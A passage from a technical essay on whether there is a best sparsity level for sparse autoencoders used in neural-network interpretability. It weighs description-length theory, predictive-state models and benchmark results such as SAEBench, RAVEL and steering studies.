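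In theory, the total number of bits should stay flat once a model has captured all the structure, but in these experiments it tended to rise. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to the compressor, which used 2,736 bits for the noise in the cross when about 1,810 would have been enough. This inefficiency is useful because it gives the total a clear minimum. An SAE is inefficient in the same way, since a latent that fits random noise takes more bits than it saves. But the position of the minimum then depends partly on how inefficient each part of the code is.

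### Curves with corners

Even with perfect codes, the data might not favor one trade-off between code length and error. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that individual strings can have rate–distortion curves of almost any shape, within the basic limits on how fast a curve can fall.

In their example, the distortion is the share of wrong digits in a description of a string of a million binary digits. A description of about 82,000 bits gets one digit in six wrong, a slightly shorter one gets one in three wrong, and an exact one takes about 732,000 bits. The curve of error against description length has a corner at 82,000 bits, where a few more bits halve the error, and anyone who had to choose an operating point for this string would probably choose that corner. Other strings have smooth curves, and some have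 several corners, each marking a level of structure.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi also found that these differences partly disappear when averaged over many strings. A frontier plot for an SAE averages over many tokens, so the curves for single tokens could have corners at different values of L0 even though the average is smooth, as in the formula Gao and colleagues fitted. If so, no single L0 would be right for every token, but a method like Ramírez and Sapiro's could still find a good number of active latents for each one.

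### Is an SAE's residual noise?

The code for equal Gaussian noise would work well if SAE residuals had no structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well these residuals can be predicted. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 tokens and fitted linear functions that predict an SAE's residual from the original activation. These functions explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE. The residual's squared length was easier to predict, with linear fits explaining 70% to 95% of its variance for most SAEs.

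The receiver can't use this linear relationship to shorten the code, because it doesn't have the original activation. Suppose an SAE leaves out 100 dimensions. Its error in those dimensions equals the activation, so a linear function of the activation predicts that part of the error perfectly, even if the receiver can't predict it at all. But the result is still evidence against assuming equal variances. Engels and colleagues interpret it as showing that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. If so, a sender who knew which subspaces these were could use a shorter code. They also found that large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do, so a good code would allow for larger errors on some tokens than on others.

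By contrast, the rest of the residual, which no linear function of the activation predicts, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the SAEs became wider at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the predictable part explained 46% of the variance, and the one trained on the unpredictable part explained 41% and had somewhat less interpretable latents. They suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. But it isn't pure noise, since an SAE could explain some of it.

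The training data also affect how much structure an SAE leaves in its residual. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained specifically for clinical text. The specialised SAEs left smaller residuals, and linear functions predicted less of them. Another dictionary can therefore describe some of the structure that a general SAE misses.

A researcher who noticed this structure could encode the residual in fewer bits, which would make additional latents harder to justify. The improved code might contain a second dictionary. What counted as pattern and what counted as noise would then depend on which dictionary the researcher called the SAE, even though the total length would be the same either way.

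### Noise relative to a class of descriptions

A receiver who decodes the message by running GPT-2 on the text needs no residual, and sending the network's weights adds little to the message. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, which take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, or 4 bits per token over a billion tokens. The text takes at most another 15.6 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE's latents alone. If any program may serve as the model, the shortest complete description will use something like the network itself, and the only noise will be whatever is unpredictable in the text.

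Dennett's frame F, whose dots look random but come from a short program, is such a case, and so is the mouse picture without added noise. An SAE's residual is noise only relative to descriptions that add up a few directions from a dictionary. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) includes this condition in its definition, under which what remains after the best model is random "relative to that model class". Researchers restrict the class because they want descriptions that people can understand, a reason that doesn't come from code length.

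Changing the class of dictionaries can turn noise into structure. Fel and colleagues built dictionaries from blocks of directions and tested them on artificial data made by adding points from circles, spheres and other curved shapes. The blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In the vision model InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found many separate latents for curves at different angles, but one block covered all the angles. Fel and colleagues attribute the many latents to the SAE rather than the network. If they are right, the best L0 for single directions partly measures how many straight pieces it takes to approximate a curved shape.

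We also can't check whether a residual is random relative to all programs, because a shorter description may always exist. De Rooij and Vitányi say that their method would do badly on the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate but an ordinary compressor can't shorten. In their experiments with the cross, they needed to know what the original looked like to tell whether the method had worked.

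### A best model at every level

Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, start from prediction instead of reproduction. They group the pasts of a process that lead to the same probabilities for its future, and call each group a causal state. Suppose a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either digit with equal probability. Only the last digit helps predict the next one, so the process has two causal states, however long its history. The causal states are the simplest model that predicts as well as the whole past does.

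A simpler model has to give up some predictive power. Still and Crutchfield find the best model at each level of complexity by minimising

I(past; model) + β · I(past; future | model).

The first term is the number of bits the model keeps about the past. The second is the predictive information the model has lost, measured as the information the past still contains about the future once we know the model's state. Increasing β gives accuracy more weight, and as β goes to infinity, the method recovers the causal states exactly.

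Their main example is a process with infinitely many causal states, but it had six when they used pasts of five digits and futures of two.

| States in the model | Bits kept about the past | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The curve bends near three states, and Still and Crutchfield call the three-state model a good compromise. They don't claim that the process has three states, or that the other models are wrong. Two of the three states match the two most distinctive predictions of the full model, and the third summarises the rest, so the smaller model is a coarser version of the larger one. For some processes, such as a repeating sequence, the curve is a straight line with no bend, and each bit added to the model adds exactly one bit of predictive information. With limited data, a model that exceeds a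 certain accuracy also starts to fit chance features of the sample.

This approach gives Dennett more of what he wanted than the minimal sufficient statistic does. Jones and Brown can both have the best model at their own level of complexity, and the curve gives no reason to prefer either level. But the curve also has an end point, which is determined by the process and not by the observer. If Brown's rule refines Jones's, Brown is closer to that end point, so the two patterns can be equally good compromises without being equally complete. Jones does worse under the minimal sufficient statistic, because the structure he treats as noise counts as a failure of his model. In both theories, when one pattern refines the other, the two can be equal only in usefulness.

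For SAEs, the two approaches differ mainly in what counts as an error. A complete code has to reproduce every part of the activation, including any part that the rest of the network doesn't use. In Still and Crutchfield's theory, dropping details of the past that don't affect the future doesn't count as an error. If we treat an activation as the past and the network's later computation as the future, a large residual could have no effect on that computation, and a small one could contain the only information that affects it.

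## Do prediction and intervention favour one sparsity level?

Dennett's test of a pattern is whether someone could get rich by betting on it, and Jones's and Brown's patterns both pass, with different amounts of noise. A researcher can make similar bets with an SAE by reading a description of a latent and predicting which texts will activate it, using latents to predict a fact about a text, or changing a latent's strength and predicting how the network's output will change. If these predictions were all most accurate at the same L0, we would have a reason to prefer that L0 whatever we wanted the SAE for.

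### SAEBench by sparsity level

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Five of the benchmark's eight measures are bets in Dennett's sense. On these five, scores were somewhat better at some L0 values than at others, mainly among the widest SAEs trained on Gemma.

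| Task | What earns a high score | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | A language model describes a latent and predicts from the description which texts activate it | Low |
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier predicts a label, such as sentiment, from one to five latents | Moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switching off a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession | Moderate |
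| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Changing latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone | Above 400 |

RAVEL comes closest to testing a prediction about the network itself. Researchers record how strongly the latents activate on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", then copy the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris. The network should now give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there.

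Karvonen and colleagues didn't expect SAEs to score best on RAVEL and TPP at such a high L0. They suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, which fits the mixing that occurs in artificial models. But RAVEL also involves learning which latents to copy, and an SAE with more active latents offers more to choose from. The higher RAVEL scores may therefore be partly due to the test's design as well as to the features.

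SAEBench concludes that no L0 is best for every task and suggests 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. It does not combine its measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The same objection applies to the suggested range, which would shift if the benchmark contained more tasks like RAVEL.

The benchmark also tests unlearning. Researchers find latents that fire more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia articles, and set them to negative values whenever they fire. The network should then do worse on questions about hazardous biology but not on other subjects. We can learn little about L0 from this test, because Gemma 2 2B scored well enough for a meaningful test on only one of the existing question sets.

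### Results outside the benchmark

Studies of other tasks disagree too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained sparse probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Width made almost no difference, while a higher L0 seemed to improve the probes. Like the probing peak near an L0 of 200 in Gemma 2 2B, this favours a higher L0 than most published SAEs have. But an ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations did better than the SAE probes, so a high L0 may help simply because the SAE then loses less of the information in the activation.

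SAEs with a low L0 best predicted the effects of fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a score, computed from an SAE, that predicts how fine-tuning will change a model's results in different subjects. On Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.78 at an L0 of 13, 0.77 at 22, 0.72 at 37, 0.75 at 63 and 0.65 at 109. The paper attributes the advantage of low L0 to more monosemantic latents. I would put less weight on the trend because the test, MMLU-Pro, covers only 14 subjects. With 14 data points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.43 to 0.93.

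Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations to change what the network writes, does not clearly work better at any one sparsity level. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sparsity at the same layer. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted how well steering made the model refuse harmful requests while staying useful. Success seemed to depend on whether an SAE happened to contain directions relevant to jailbreaks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports signs that SAEs with low and high sparsity can both be used for steering, and that the method used to label latents makes a large difference. In *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE latents to guide the creation of training data, varying k from 10 to 40 barely changed the results.

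The choice of test data can matter as much as the choice of L0. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new SAE design clearly outperformed older ones on SAEBench's probing tasks at both k = 40 and k = 80, but it was only marginally better on the 113 data sets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. SAEBench's original probing test has five data sets, so the L0 that scores best on it may not be the best on other data.

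### How much the scores can tell us

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that probes on one Gemma Scope SAE were right 76.3% of the time with a single latent and 80.0% with five. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, someone betting on the probes' predictions could double their money about every 4.8 bets with one latent and every 3.6 with five.

Other scores are too unreliable to rank sparsity levels. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probes with five latents, a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs would be large enough to trust, but for TPP with 50 latents switched off, the difference would have to be 0.083, and the average score was only 0.094. With 50 or more latents switched off, the TPP score also fell during training for every SAE Chanin tested, as if training made the SAEs worse.

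Chanin then used the artificial model with 16,384 known features. At its standard setting, TPP was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how closely the latents matched the true directions. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP's higher scores at an L0 above 400 are therefore weak evidence in favour of that range. RAVEL's combined score hardly varied between runs, which makes its result more credible, but RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

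The artificial model also gives a reason why the best L0 might differ between tasks even if the network has a fixed set of features. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, the latents' directions still matched the true ones well, but for most kinds of SAE their firing became less accurate once L0 passed a clear optimum. Someone who wants directions for steering could therefore prefer a higher L0 than someone who wants to detect when a feature is present.

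### An audit based on a theorem about minima

In another audit from May 2026, Mencattini and colleagues used theory to judge the measures. They had proved that loosening the limits on L0 and error can never raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity, so they reasoned that a good measure of polysemanticity should show the same tendency. They checked whether nine SAEBench measures did so on SAEs trained on Gemma.

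They looked at pairs in which one SAE has lower L0 than the other, lower error, or both, and is worse on neither. V is the share of these pairs in which a measure rates that SAE as less polysemantic. They treat V = 0 as ideal and V = 0.5 as chance. On TopK SAEs, V was 0.89 for automated interpretation, 0.76 for unlearning and 0.35 for sparse probing. They conclude that no widely used measure clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretation, the most expensive, is the worst.

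The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it concerns the best possible SAE within each set of limits, not the SAEs that people have trained. Suppose SAE A has an L0 of 50, an error of 0.20 and a polysemanticity of 0.3, while SAE B is worse in every respect, with an L0 of 60, an error of 0.25 and a polysemanticity of 0.5. A perfectly accurate measure would rate A as purer, and this would count against the measure in the audit. But A also satisfies B's looser limits, so the lowest polysemanticity within those limits is at most 0.3, as the theorem requires.

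A perfect measure could therefore have a V of 1 on a collection of SAEs that differ mainly in how well they were trained. Results on ReLU SAEs, an older kind, suggest that the collection matters. On these SAEs, automated interpretation had a V of 0.99, and sparse probing had a V of 0.71, up from 0.35, even though the measure was the same.

The audit can't rank operating points. If two SAEs lie on the same frontier, one has lower L0 and the other has lower error, so V never counts that pair.

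### What counts as an error

Every comparison of L0 values also depends on how we measure what the SAE loses. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 2), and the later layers use only the second coordinate.

| Coordinates the SAE keeps | L0 | Squared error | Squared error in what later layers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| First and third | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 13 | 0 |

The second active latent reduces the squared error from 5 to 1, which easily justifies adding it by that measure. But it does nothing to better reproduce the effect on later layers, and the SAE with by far the largest squared error reproduces that effect perfectly.

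One alternative is to measure the change in the network's output. SAEBench uses the "loss recovered", which compares the increase in the network's loss from using the SAE's reconstruction with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If the network's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 8.8 of the 9.0 units, or 98%. Even with a score this high, the increase of 0.2 can be a substantial loss of quality for a language model. Researchers can also train the SAE to reduce this kind of error by adding a penalty to its loss for changes in the network's output.

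Another alternative is to ask which facts someone could still read from the reconstruction. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, considers readouts, which are linear predictors fitted to the activations. If the rows of X are n activations and r is a penalty that keeps the predictor's weights small, the best predictor turns a list of target values y into the predictions K_X y, where

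K_X = X(XᵀX + n·r·I)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The damage to that readout is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², the squared difference between predictions fitted to the activations and predictions fitted to the reconstructions. Deshpande proves that L0 and squared error don't determine this damage. In a two-dimensional example, two reconstructions both use one latent per input and have a squared error of 0.25, but each damages a readout that the other preserves perfectly.

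Measuring damage to readouts can favour a different number of directions than measuring squared error. Deshpande works out a simplified case in which the reconstruction may use a limited number of perpendicular directions and all readouts matter equally. If s is the total squared strength of a direction over the data, leaving it out adds s to the squared error but only (s / (s + n·r))² to the damage to readouts. Suppose n·r = 1, and the activations have one direction with s = 100 and ten with s = 1. Keeping only the strong direction leaves 10 of 110 units of squared error, or 9%. It leaves 72% of the possible damage to readouts, because omitting a weak direction does about a quarter as much damage as omitting the strong one, while adding only a hundredth as much squared error. Someone who accepts a loss of 10% therefore needs one direction if they measure squared error and ten if they measure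 damage to readouts.

Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with an extra penalty for damage to readouts, at a target L0 of 32. These SAEs did 10.6% to 11.4% less damage to readouts than ordinary SAEs, at almost the same L0 and squared error. They also changed the network's predictions on ordinary text slightly less. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the network must identify which of two people received something. On Pythia 160M, probes using five latents were slightly less accurate with the penalty than without it. So which of two SAEs ranks higher can depend on the measure, even when their sparsity and reconstruction error hardly differ. These experiments didn't compare L0 values, but we should expect the same problem when L0 varies too.

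### Bets that pay on a random network

Successful prediction also doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on these randomized models, mostly with k = 32, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. The descriptions often predicted where the latents would fire about as well as descriptions of the trained models' latents did, especially for the larger models.

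A random network can still give the same word a similar activation each time it appears. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, and the description predicts where it will fire. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The descriptions then did little better than chance, which confirmed that the consistency matters.

The number of different tokens that activated each latent did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they responded to only one or a few. Trained networks therefore contain more abstract patterns, but the usual score doesn't reward SAEs for finding them. This weakens the case for a low L0, since automated interpretation is the main task on which a low L0 does well.

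Sparse probing has a similar weakness, because probes can do very well with a mediocre dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values during training. When probes could use five latents, these SAEs came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. In Chanin's artificial model, probes with 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, although the average similarity between latents and true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

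### Latents for reasoning, or for the word "wait"

Sparsity can also favour a superficial sign of something over the thing itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain this with a simple model. When a network reasons, its activation is

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

The direction v₁ represents a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which often appears in written reasoning. The vector g varies with the content and wording of the reasoning and is spread randomly over many other directions. An L1 penalty with weight λ reduces every strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength is smaller than that. It therefore removes many small strengths, even if together they matter as much as the cue.

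Suppose a and b are both 1 and g is spread over 100 directions, so its typical strength in each is about 0.1. Even if the dictionary contains all the right directions, the results depend heavily on λ.

| λ | Strength of the cue | Other latents active, on average | Share of the rest's squared length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 62 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues prove that the amount kept falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, and prove a similar result for TopK. If reasoning is spread across many directions, a sparser SAE will miss more of it while still finding the cue. This is a reason to avoid a very low L0 when studying complex behaviour, though it doesn't identify a best value.

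They then tested latents that were much more active on written reasoning than on other text, taking the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data. Inserting a few of the words most strongly associated with a latent into ordinary text raised the activity of 45% to 90% of these latents. For 248 of the others, they used a language model to search for ordinary text that activated the latent and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. The search found counterexamples for all 248, and Ma and colleagues classified none of these latents as a genuine reasoning feature.

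This is a much harsher test than Dennett's. A language model had up to ten rounds to find texts on which a latent failed, so a latent that was right 95% of the time could still have failed the test. In Dennett's example, Jones makes money with a rule that is wrong about a third of the time. The experiments show that a researcher who uses a latent to predict "reasoning" may really be predicting phrases like "let's break down", but they didn't vary L0, so they don't show that a less sparse SAE would have found better latents.

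### Does changing the latent change the behaviour?

One response to these results is that a pattern in a network is real only if changing it changes what the network does. This is a looser version of Millière's test for algorithms.

Taken literally, the rule excludes very little, because nearly any direction will change the output if we push the activation far enough along it. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.036 with the direction that controls a given output. If the output responds linearly, pushing about 28 times as far along the random direction has the same effect on it as pushing along the controlling direction.

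A large effect doesn't confirm the latent's description either. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with three of their supposed reasoning latents, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, though they call the changes minimal in their abstract. At least two of these latents had a considerable effect, but it is hard to conclude more from the drop in accuracy, because steering strongly enough in many other directions would also disrupt the model.

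A better rule would require an intervention to have the predicted effect and leave other things unchanged, as RAVEL does. This counts against latents that mix features, because changing one alters several things at once, so it gives some reason to avoid a very low L0. But it doesn't exclude a coarse latent just because a finer one exists. If one latent controls whether the network predicts an animal and another controls whether it predicts a dog, both can pass.

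We could rank two SAEs that pass by comparing how accurately they predict the effects of many changes, but we would again have to choose how much extra accuracy justifies another active latent.

Average scores also don't show whether two SAEs refine or contradict each other. Suppose one SAE correctly predicts the results of 70 out of 100 interventions and a less sparse one correctly predicts 80. The less sparse SAE may be right about the same 70 and ten more, as Brown's rule nearly is for the dots. Or both may be right on only 50, with the sparser SAE alone right on 20 and the less sparse one alone right on 30. In that case, discarding the sparser SAE would lose 20 correct predictions, even though the less sparse one scores higher overall. Researchers could distinguish these cases by running the same interventions with both SAEs and comparing the predictions one by one.
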